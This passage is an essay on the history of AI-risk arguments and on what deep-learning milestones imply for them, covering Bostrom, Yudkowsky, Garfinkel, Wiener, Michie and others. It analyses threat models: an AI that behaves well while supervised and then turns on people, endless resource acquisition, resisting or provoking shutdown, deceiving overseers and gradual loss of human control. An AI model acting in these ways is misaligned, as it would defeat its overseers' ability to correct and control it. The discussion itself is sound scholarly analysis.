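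If waiting improves its odds, the AI does better by cooperating first. Bostrom pointed out that a machine could behave well as long as that was the best way to get paperclips, or decimals of pi, and then turn on people when its situation changed. Its makers could therefore infer very little from its good behaviour under supervision about what it would do once it no longer needed them.

Bostrom argued that even a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might not stop an AI from continuing to acquire resources. After making them, the AI could not be completely certain that it had counted correctly and met every specification. One inspection might raise its confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent, and another to 99.99. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if further checks have no downside for the AI and no other action scores higher, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring resources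 to do so. This argument assumes that the AI is an expected-utility maximiser. A program designed to stop at 99 percent confidence would make its 32 paperclips and halt.

Bostrom assumed no particular architecture, and even allowed for an intelligent system so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. But he also thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values, and that depends on how people build the machine. It is plausible if programmers write the goal down, because "count the grains of sand" is short and a full account of human values would be endless. Nobody writes down the goal of a trained network, and it is far from obvious that training would produce an obsession with sand more readily than a muddled imitation of the people in its data. Much of the fear the paperclip example inspires comes from assuming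 that such goals are likely, not just possible.

### How different the machines were

People who doubt that deep learning has much to do with the older arguments often say that those arguments were framed around different architectures, which is about half true. Good expected a neural network that learned by reinforcement, so the claim is plainly false of him. It is true of Bostrom in 1998 only in that he expected the wrong learning rule, since he had the right general kind of machine. The claim fits Yudkowsky best, because his seed AI understands its own design and rewrites it part by part. A trained network has no such design to read, and would more likely improve on itself by helping to train a successor.

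Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 wrote about how an agent with goals would choose and left open what it would be made of, so their arguments apply to a trained network to the extent that it pursues goals and plans ahead. None of the writers discussed here explained how a network trained on many examples would come to do that, or what goals it would have. The argument for an intelligence explosion applies to deep learning almost unchanged, but the argument that the resulting machine would be hostile to human interests needs an extra premise about what training produces.

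| Text | Year | Argument | Machine the author assumed | Does the argument need that machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, perceptron lecture | 1959 | A good enough machine designs better ones, with utopia or extermination to follow | Partly random neural networks joined to an ordinary computer | Not for the explosion. The short warning time depends on machines being useless below a critical size |
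| Good, ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | Intelligence explosion, safe only if the machine is docile | A huge neural network taught like a child | No |
| Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | 1998 | Hardware will soon match the brain, and superintelligence will follow human-level AI | Brain-like networks with learning rules from neuroscience | For the dates, yes. For what follows human-level AI, no |
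| Yudkowsky, seed AI | 2002 | Self-improvement passes a threshold and does not stop at human level | A designed system of specialised parts that rewrites its own code | Partly. It needs an AI that can improve AI, though not by editing itself |
| Omohundro, basic drives | 2008 | Almost any goal leads to self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition | Any goal-seeking system, which turns itself into an explicit utility maximiser | It needs goals and foresight. An explicit utility function makes the drives stronger |
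| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | 2012 | Orthogonality and instrumental convergence | An abstract agent with final goals | Not for the theses. Endless acquisition for the sake of 32 paperclips needs a strict maximiser |

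## Reasoning: which parts of the case deep-learning progress bears on

Anyone who accepts the case for AI risk accepts five claims, and a sceptic can doubt any one of them separately:

1. Human-level AI is possible.
2. It is near.
3. It will pursue goals.
4. By default those goals will be wrong, so that people would not want the results.
5. People will not correct the error in time.

A result like AlexNet's or AlphaGo's, however impressive, is evidence for one of these claims only if it was more likely in a world where the claim is true than in one where it is false. By this standard, deep-learning progress bears mainly on the first two claims.

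### What AlexNet and AlphaGo are evidence for

Human brains are physical objects, so many people who had thought about it already accepted that a machine with human-level intelligence was possible. AlexNet supports this claim only weakly, because there was little doubt about it beforehand.

How strongly an AI milestone suggests that human-level AI is near depends on the methods behind it. Yudkowsky (2017) explained this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* by comparing AlphaGo with Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers used techniques that were hard to apply to anything except chess, so in 1997 people mostly learned that a machine can play chess without much general ability. AlphaGo looked to him like the product of fairly general techniques applied to one game, and he concluded that existing methods would probably go further than he had thought. He also lowered his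 opinion of the human brain's learning abilities, because he would have expected them to be hardest to match in Go. But he warned that the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, which is a reason to discount every milestone a little, including AlphaGo.

AlexNet is no evidence about whether AI will pursue goals, because it only labelled pictures. AlphaGo is weak evidence that AI will, since it planned ahead to win, but its designers chose that aim and built the search. Deep learning bears on this claim more through economics. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources, with no single agent in charge. Burden et al. doubt that this would last. They think deep learning has shown that one network trained on a whole task usually beats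 a system assembled from parts, which would give companies a commercial reason to build general agents. They also report an argument that goal-directed systems would earn more and learn faster, for instance by choosing which examples to study. They still conclude that goal-directed AI is not guaranteed.

AlexNet is slight evidence against the claim that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Nobody knew how to write down a rule for telling a leopard from a jaguar in a photograph, but the network learned to do it from labelled examples. Perhaps a network could also learn what people mean by "help" or "harm" without a definition. AlphaGo is not evidence either way on this question, because the rules of Go define winning exactly.

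The claim that people will fail to correct the error in time is the hardest to test. AlphaGo's win is slight evidence for it, because the win came years before many specialists expected, and people who misjudge when a capability will arrive may prepare too late. But AI has mostly improved step by step, and the weaker systems that come first give people a chance to notice problems. Burden et al. cite a historical investigation that found sudden jumps in technology to be rare, though they add that continuous progress could still look very fast.

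They also describe a puzzle about off switches. An expected-utility maximiser will resist being switched off if it gives that outcome a low score, and will try to make people press the switch if it gives it a high score. If its designers balance the scores so that it is indifferent, it has reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they go badly. Neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo had any representation of an off switch, so their success is not evidence about whether designers can solve this puzzle.

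### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. To keep the calculation short, "human-level AI by a given date" covers the first two claims and "dangerous goals" covers the next two.

Suppose that before 2012 a researcher puts the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 0.2. She thinks that if it arrives, the chance that it has dangerous goals is 0.2, and that if it has them, the chance that people fail to correct them is 0.25. She therefore puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01.

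After a decade of progress, she raises her first number to 0.8. The total becomes 0.04, four times as high, although her estimate of the chance of dangerous goals has not changed. She then finds that trained systems understand human intentions well, and she lowers the chance of dangerous goals to 0.1. The total falls to 0.02, which is still twice its starting value. The chance of dangerous goals would have to fall to 0.05 to return the total to where it started.

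Other people could reasonably react differently to the same progress. One might think trained networks are more dangerous than designed machines, because nobody can read a network's goals from its weights. Another might think that if advanced AI arrives early, there will be less time to correct mistakes.

| Case | Human-level AI by 2050 | Dangerous goals, if it arrives | Failure to correct them | Total |
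|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the progress | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Progress changes only the date | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Trained systems also grasp intentions well | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Trained systems seem harder to trust | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Early arrival leaves less time for correction | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Moving from 0.2 to 0.8 takes a lot of evidence. The odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so the evidence must be 16 times as likely if human-level AI is coming by 2050 as if it is not. If AlphaGo's victory was four times as likely in the first case, which is generous for a single board game, it would take the researcher from 0.2 to 0.5. She would need a second, independent result of the same strength to reach 0.8. Someone who went from indifference to alarm after one Go match probably held unusual beliefs about Go or was also reacting to something else, such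 as other people's alarm.

### Changing a belief and changing a priority

Progress can also make people work on a danger without making them think it more probable. Suppose someone has always been sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually, and thinks there is a 0.05 chance that it will cause a catastrophe. In 2016 AlphaGo moves his expected arrival date from 2100 to 2050, but his estimate of the risk stays at 0.05. If he thinks preparation takes 30 years, he now has to start in 2020 instead of 2070.

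The researcher's total rose only because her question had a deadline. Progress changes the probability for someone who asks about 2050, but only the urgency for someone who asks whether it will ever happen and never doubted that the machine would be built.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the distance of advanced AI is no excuse for waiting to work on its risks. In 2017 he added Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. But most institutions tend to put off distant problems, so some of the money and research that followed the deep-learning milestones could have come from people who decided to act sooner, though their beliefs about the risk had hardly changed.

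### Garfinkel's aeroplane windows

Some people who followed deep learning closely thought it weakened part of the case. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with Garfinkel, a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Garfinkel had found the arguments quite convincing when he first came across them, and still wanted more people to work on AI safety. But he was uneasy that millions of dollars and many careers rested on arguments that few sceptical experts had examined point by point.

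Garfinkel criticised, among other things, the inference from instrumental convergence that an advanced machine will probably seize resources because most possible goals would lead a capable machine to do so. He replied that people cannot predict a technology by counting its possible designs. For example, there are about 10³⁰ ways to leave 100 aeroplane windows open or closed, and only one has them all closed, but engineers always choose that one. A forecast should therefore consider how the design is selected and whether that process favours harmless designs.

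He thought machine learning was such a process, or at least could be. A small change to a network's weights rarely changes its behavior radically, and developers look at the results as they go. If progress is gradual, they should see minor deceptions and failures in weak systems before they build strong ones.

He also argued that ability and good behaviour develop together. In the older thought experiments, someone first builds a superintelligence and then has to give it a goal, such as moving a strawberry onto a plate without destroying the world. Garfinkel used a house-cleaning robot to show why machine learning doesn't work in that order. Suppose programmers reward a simulated robot for removing dust. It will throw out dusty valuables and rip open couch cushions to reach the dust inside. They can add rules about which objects to keep, but they can't write rules that capture everything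 a good cleaner knows. To get a useful robot, they need methods that teach it what people want, such as rating its behaviour or letting it watch a human clean. Until those methods work, developers have no robot worth selling, and they wouldn't keep making the dust remover more powerful.

If he was right, safety researchers are less obviously racing against everyone else, because companies can't sell capable machines without first solving some of the safety problem. Garfinkel made a similar point about machines that take instructions too literally. A system that learned from human ratings, or from examples of people carrying out requests, would presumably learn the common-sense reading of a request, so it would have no obvious reason to take apart the planet if told to increase a factory's output of paperclips.

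Garfinkel gave several reasons to remain worried:

- Bad city planning is harder to spot than a torn couch. A planning system could be good enough for a city to use while still aiming at something subtly wrong.
- Somebody who wants to cause destruction might build a single-minded machine on purpose.
- A system can behave differently in conditions unlike its training. Garfinkel thought that at the time this mostly meant incompetence, as when a self-driving car meets its first icy road. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had begun to argue that future systems might pursue the wrong goal competently. Their analogy was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and ended up with people who use birth control.

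Garfinkel admitted that he didn't fully understand the argument about evolution, and he wanted to see it worked out in more detail.

Burden et al. accept that the selection process is what matters, but they call the evidence on how well it will work unclear. A system's skill at deception might improve suddenly even while its other abilities improve gradually, and then developers would not see the warning signs Garfinkel expected. They also grant that ability and good behaviour are entangled, but they still think people are racing against a deadline. In their view, alignment, the work of making a system act on its operators' values, is proving harder than making systems more capable, and a powerful enough system would be fatal even if only slightly misaligned.

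The point about deception is good, but the claim about slight misalignment is weaker because it assumes what Garfinkel disputes. He suspected that a machine that kills people for their atoms is far off target, and that training would seldom miss by so much.

Burden et al. are more convincing when they say that the danger doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. They describe a scenario in which companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems trained on measures such as reported crime or paper profits. The systems get steadily better at raising those numbers, and people gradually lose control. They also cite an evaluation that estimated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070.

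The same milestones everyone else saw gave Garfinkel a reason to take powerful AI seriously and a reason to doubt the claim about goals. Progress alone therefore doesn't determine how worried an informed person should be. That also depends on whether the person thinks learning what people want is enough to make a machine act on it. The experiments on trained networks are better evidence on that question than any argument from 2020.

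### A worry from 1879

If people worried about AI long before deep learning, it may seem that deep learning can't support the worry. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over this after *AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) reprinted "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter by the novelist George Eliot.

Eliot's narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the light ones. He imagines a machine that draws the right conclusion, which somebody will later improve into one that finds true premises. He supposes that machines will in time feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and that natural selection will drive humans out. His friend Trost objects that machines depend on people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly article on the chapter, Small finds Eliot strikingly prescient, more about how people would come to argue over machines than about the machines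 themselves.

The end of the chapter matters most for the progress explanation. Trost asks whose premises these are, and the narrator admits that nobody really holds them. He says they are to real belief as "walking on the head for a show" is to running away from an explosion. In 1879 a writer could set out the worry, call it logical and present it as something no one believed. Anyone who thinks progress made AI risk credible has to explain how people came to believe it.

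A commenter on *AI Doomerism in 1879* saw a tension between worried people's claim that writers foresaw the danger in the nineteenth century and their claim that their own fears rest on a technical understanding of today's networks. He argued that if Eliot could reach the conclusion without knowing any of the technical details, those details can't be what supports it. He suggested that the worry might instead come from a philosophical stance, such as a conviction that artificial life is bad by default.

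Another commenter replied that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without understanding aerodynamics, and nobody concludes that the Wright brothers' confidence had nothing to do with aerodynamics. An idea's origin is separate from what later makes it probable, so Eliot's reasoning can introduce a possibility and evidence from machine learning can then raise or lower its probability. This commenter had moderately lowered their own estimate after looking at real AI systems.

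The objector then narrowed his claim to people who think catastrophe more likely than not, and doubted that technical facts had convinced them. He agreed that a nineteenth-century reader could have thought catastrophe possible. Another commenter made the same distinction as the worked example. A person can believe on first principles that human-level AI would probably be disastrous, and then become much more worried simply because better test results suggest it will arrive soon. The objector replied that expecting AI soon does not by itself justify expecting disaster, since it was always reasonable to believe that AI would come eventually.

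The objector was right about the chance of disaster once human-level AI exists. If arguments from the 2000s had already led someone to put that chance at 90 percent, AlexNet did not produce the estimate, and nobody should present it as a finding about neural networks. But he was wrong to treat the arrival of human-level AI as settled and irrelevant to the case for AI risk. In 1879, and still in 2005, a reasonable person could doubt that it would arrive within a lifetime, and deep learning removed much of that doubt.

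### No fire alarm

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no visible milestone would ever bring general agreement that advanced AI was close and that it was time to act. This prediction conflicts with the progress explanation.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time. When two actors in the room pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10 percent. Of eight groups of three real students, five failed to report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation was that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it helps because everyone hears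 it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but none that would make people agree it was time to act. People can always argue about what a milestone means, as they did with Deep Blue, or say that the task turned out to be easier than it looked. Experts also don't reliably foresee breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

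Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called human-level AI distant had worked out why. At a conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions, including a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. If a belief that AI is far away is not based on a model of progress, there is no specific claim for a milestone to refute.

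He expected scientists to be convinced only when they could see how to build such a machine with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them in ways that still seemed magical. By then, he thought, it would be nearly over. His institute, MIRI, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which quoted his warning that people who wait would "not act until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

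On this view, embarrassment held people back more than lack of evidence did, so the events that mattered would be those that made worrying respectable. Yudkowsky's examples are Bostrom publishing *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk tweeting about it, and Russell openly joining the cause. His account predicts that concern should follow respected people's willingness to speak, whereas the progress explanation ties it to what the machines achieved.

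But his claim was about general agreement, and recognition can spread while the field remains divided. Milestones did persuade some individuals. Yudkowsky revised his views because of AlphaGo, and a reader of the essay wrote that the fall of Go had made him "far more worried". The split between Hinton and LeCun after ChatGPT fits the prediction that a milestone would leave experts in disagreement. He also predicted that any general panic would come about by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and would have nothing to do with how close the technology was. That prediction did less well, since public alarm in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, which was a real advance.

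Grace (2021), writing for the research project AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood fire alarms. She cited a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a person surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. She argued that alarms often fail to move a group and that people escape most dangers without one. Evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow.

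Grace accepted that fear of looking foolish slows this down, but she thought it still happens. On her account, progress could be one of several things that increase concern, and concern would rise gradually, with no single milestone settling the matter.

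## Historical comparison: earlier advances in AI and the concern that followed them

AI made famous advances long before 2012. If visible progress were enough to make people worry about AI risk, those advances should have caused concern too. A few did start arguments about machines taking control, beginning with a program that played checkers, but others that were just as famous started almost none.

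### A checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent much of the 1950s teaching a computer to play checkers. His program couldn't search every line of play, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. The program periodically reviewed the record of earlier games and adopted the weights that best fitted the winning ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

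In December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), spoke about such programs to a meeting of scientists in Chicago. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. He wrote that a program that revises its own policy can surprise its author and has already escaped the author's "completely effective control".

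He then argued that this could be dangerous, because designers of a learning machine lose track of how it reaches its conclusions. It also works much faster than they do, so they may realise too late that they should switch it off. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. The machine also pursues exactly the goal it has. A bottle factory set to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles could win on points and destroy the country it was defending. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire".

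Norbert Wiener's paper contains most of the modern worry that machines will be given the wrong goals and corrected too late, though it does not discuss an intelligence explosion or Omohundro's drives. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, notes that the paper overlaps strongly with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

Wiener had some of his concern before the checkers program. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the newspaper never ran. The draft included the genies and the warning that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. He was calmer in 1952, when, as Samuel (1981) quotes him in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he said that machines threatened people only by embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings", because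 they were far simpler than brains. By 1959 he no longer offered that reassurance. Most likely, progress changed what he feared, from people using machines stupidly to people losing control of them.

Samuel, who knew the program best, was not worried. He answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes his argument that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and can carry out only intentions that its programmer supplied or that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Newspapers covered both men. One headline read "Machines That Think Held Evil", and another reported that IBM's experts saw no threat.

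*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in *Fortune*, gave Samuel's view at more length. Samuel expected that programs would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would keep people in charge. He admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

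Samuel worked for a company that sold computers, so his lack of concern is weaker evidence than the concern of someone with nothing to gain from expressing it. His argument is also flawed, because a programmer can write the rule for adjusting the weights without knowing what weights will result, which is why the program beat him.

Wiener was still warning about computers in February 1964, a month before he died. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he agreed that there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, though he blamed human laziness and "gadget worshipers", and called a robot takeover science fiction unless people handed everything over. His warning had reached a leading journal, the newspapers and a national magazine, but he left no organisation to carry it on. Burck thought the warnings of that period were one-sided, and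 took the fact that people gave them as a sign that others would listen.

### Michie's poll

Samuel's program kept improving, and by the early 1970s it played like a good county player, according to Donald Michie, the head of machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. Michie also published the first known poll of experts on when machines would match people and whether they might take over (*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, 1973).

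*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said in more than 50 years. On the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Most respondents also thought that success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

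These answers don't fit well with the view that researchers needed deep learning before they could believe in the danger. The median forecast was 50 years away, yet about half of those who answered thought the risk was more than negligible. As in the earlier example of the man who never doubted that the machine would come, researchers could believe in the danger without feeling that it was urgent.

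The poll has serious weaknesses, though:

- Michie gave no count of the people who answered the takeover question. If all 67 did, more than 30 of them saw a real risk. If only 40 did, the number was about 20, or 30 percent of the group, and those who skipped the question may have thought it silly.
- "Substantial" had no number attached, "takeover" had no definition, and "ultimate" set no date. A respondent might have meant a 5 percent chance in 300 years.
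- There were few answers to choose from. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 replies on timelines and apparently only five options, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50.
- Nobody knows how he chose the 67. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* even calls it unclear who ran the poll, although Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, a history based on Michie's papers and the Rockefeller Foundation's archives, attributes it to Michie.

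Michie said there was no objective basis for such predictions and that he could only record samples of opinion. The worst problem for this question is that nobody repeated the poll. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005, so there is no direct measurement of whether concern fell in the years when progress was disappointing.

### Villa Serbelloni

The questions came from a meeting held from 11 to 15 June 1972, when ten men gathered at the Rockefeller Foundation's villa on Lake Como to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. Michie had spent almost two years arranging it. The group included John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and researchers from Stanford, IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. The only outsider on the panel was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject.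 Michie circulated the paper on the ultraintelligent machine by Good, an old friend from his codebreaking days, along with a critical article by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. The villa's director, William Olson, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Earlier historians either left the meeting out or used it to show that the field did not care. Powell found an outline of the discussion by Cordell Green, one of the participants, which shows that the group named quite specific dangers. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Autonomous networks running a city might disregard human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or allow a democratic tyranny based on surveillance, persuasion and coercion. The group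 also feared cut-throat international competition.

Michie later described how people might lose control of computer systems. Ordinary engineers would link the computers that ran a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks. Work on robots for space and the oceans would, as a by-product, give these networks the ability to plan and decide, and city dwellers would depend on systems that nobody fully understood. This scenario requires neither an ultraintelligent machine nor a sudden leap in ability, and it resembles the gradual loss of control that Burden et al. describe. The proposed remedies also sound modern: audits of computer programs, research on programs that can understand other programs, and programs that teach people to use intelligent systems.

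The group then did almost nothing beyond signing a statement. It said that computing could already be seen to have important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". The statement did not commit anyone to further work.

### Was it too early?

McCarthy reportedly thought it was "too early to speculate". The quotation needs some care, because Powell takes it from the historian Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to come, while the archives show that he came. But it fits his general position. He thought programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, and that a machine equal to a person would pull ahead with the next generation of computers. He estimated the wait at five to five hundred years. He also described a danger in machines that improve themselves in ways nobody understands. If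 such a machine's aim is to make its designer press a reward button, it may find it easier to control the designer than to please him. He considered existing work of that kind too primitive to be dangerous, and thought decisions about how to use human-level AI could wait until people knew enough to build it.

Powell argues that "too early" was disingenuous, since the participants were speculating about the future the whole time. Michie gave them a forecasting questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, and they discussed people merging with computers. They were also willing to predict benefits from machines that did not exist. McCarthy, for example, expected AI to show people the consequences of different policies much better than they could see them in 1972. In Powell's view, the participants delayed action partly because they had faith in their own research and partly because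 they feared for their funding.

The threat to funding came from the Science Research Council, which paid for much of British AI research. It had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work in AI, to review the field. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer, although the review was supposed to be independent. Michie knew before the meeting that the review would probably hurt him. In April 1971 he had planned a conference on threats such as unemployment and military dangers, with "social responsibility" in its title. By the time it took place, the phrase had been changed to "social implications", and Green's outline gave benefits about as much room as risks.

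That change is good evidence that money affected how Michie presented the subject, but weaker evidence about why the others wanted to wait. Lighthill's review threatened Michie's laboratory far more than McCarthy's or Green's, since they worked in the United States, although government money for basic research was tightening there too. Michie, who had the most to lose, was also the most eager to continue. Powell accepts that more research is needed to show how the two motives combined in each person.

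"Too early to speculate" is also a different claim from "too early to act". A person can list dangers and think them real, yet see no useful work to do on them because nobody knows what the machines will be like. McCarthy gave roughly that reason, so he was probably sincere, even if the group's joint statement was also convenient. Whether or not the participants were sincere, they tied action to capability, so visible progress would have either met their condition for acting or removed their excuse for not acting.

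### When progress disappointed

Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, a month after the meeting. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and replies from Michie and others. Lighthill accepted that computers were useful for automation and for studying the brain and nervous system, but he saw little value in the work between the two, which he called "building robots" and which was Michie's specialty.

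He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows so fast with the size of the problem that faster computers barely help. Programs overcame this only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject. Michie's article describes how well this worked for DENDRAL, a Stanford program that identified chemical compounds from measurements. For one compound, 14,715,813 structures fitted the chemical formula. Stored knowledge of chemistry and one type of measurement cut the number to 1,284,792, and a second type of measurement left only one. None of that knowledge would have helped DENDRAL play checkers, so its success was little evidence of general intelligence.

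Lighthill had also received letters from respected scientists predicting machines cleverer than people by 2000. He treated these as more inflated promises and suggested comparing them with how earlier predictions had turned out. His criticism probably did as much as the loss of money to silence talk of danger. Anyone warning about superhuman machines had to predict that they were coming, and after 1973 predictions like that had already embarrassed the field.

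Michie kept trying, asking for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little support. He then tried to bring them together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each attempt failed for lack of money and participants. Powell recounts that Michie turned to people outside the field, inviting an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. Michie raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977. He was among those who attacked Weizenbaum's 1976 book, which condemned AI researchers for ignoring their effect on humanity.

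The field had paid some attention to AI's social effects. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) reports that the main international AI conference that year gave three sessions to funding, applications and impact. But discussion of human-level machines faded. Muehlhauser found that few experts treated them as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. He knows of only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power.

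A halt in progress is too simple an explanation for why concern faded. In Britain the Lighthill survey led to a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, but historians disagree about the rest of the world, and one whom Muehlhauser cites dates a boom in AI from 1975 to 1985. That boom is a useful test of whether progress leads to concern. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, became an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was about useful, narrow programs and not about human-level AI. Senior researchers, remembering the 1960s, warned one another during the boom not to promise too much, and they coined the phrase "AI winter"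 in one of these discussions in 1984.

### Deep Blue and Watson

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. It examined about 200 million positions a second with 480 special-purpose chips, and chess masters helped IBM's engineers adjust how it scored positions.

Early AI researchers would have thought Deep Blue's 1997 victory momentous. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer champion within ten years, and Wiener's friends expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years. But by the time Deep Blue won, specialists knew how narrow its methods were.

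The public reaction to Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue was much louder. *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover before the match under the words "The Brain's Last Stand". Afterwards the columnist Charles Krauthammer, in an article called "Be Afraid", found something alarmingly human in the machine's play in the second game. Kasparov suspected that people had secretly helped it, and the argument was about that for weeks. John McCarthy complained in *Science* that computer chess had become a sport, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He worried that the match had taught researchers too little about intelligence. IBM retired the machine, and the match led to no research programme on the dangers of AI.

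IBM's next showpiece was Watson, a question-answering system. In February 2011 it played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against the two most successful contestants in the show's history, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, and won with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. One of its wrong answers was Toronto, in the category "U.S. Cities". For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text, produced many candidate answers and scored each with more than a hundred separate methods. It had learned from old quiz questions how much weight to give each method, and it pressed the buzzer when its confidence was high enough.

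Jennings wrote on his last answer screen that he welcomed "our new computer overlords", a joke from *The Simpsons*. In an essay for *Slate*, he wrote more seriously about machines replacing knowledge workers. The philosopher John Searle argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson had understood nothing, not even that it had won. IBM began selling the technology to hospitals. People discussed jobs, understanding and medicine, but hardly mentioned extinction.

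By then the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute both existed, and Omohundro had published his argument about drives. Watson was also far better known than AlexNet would be a year and a half later. If public fame made progress persuasive, Watson should have raised more concern. However, the evidence that it raised little is mostly an absence of protest, since nobody polled AI researchers about danger after either match. Watson's effect is also hard to isolate, because deep learning followed so soon.

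### Bill Joy

In the opposite case, a warning became famous without any comparable advance in AI. In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could create products that copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious act might cause a catastrophe. He proposed abandoning some lines of research.

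Joy based his view of intelligent machines on forecasts about hardware rather than on any new AI program. He had expected the growth in computing power to slow by about 2010, until work on electronics made from single molecules persuaded him that it could continue for another twenty years. He thought that by 2030 machines might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for a robot species that could displace humans. He also drew on books by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he said that a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 had first made him take the idea seriously.

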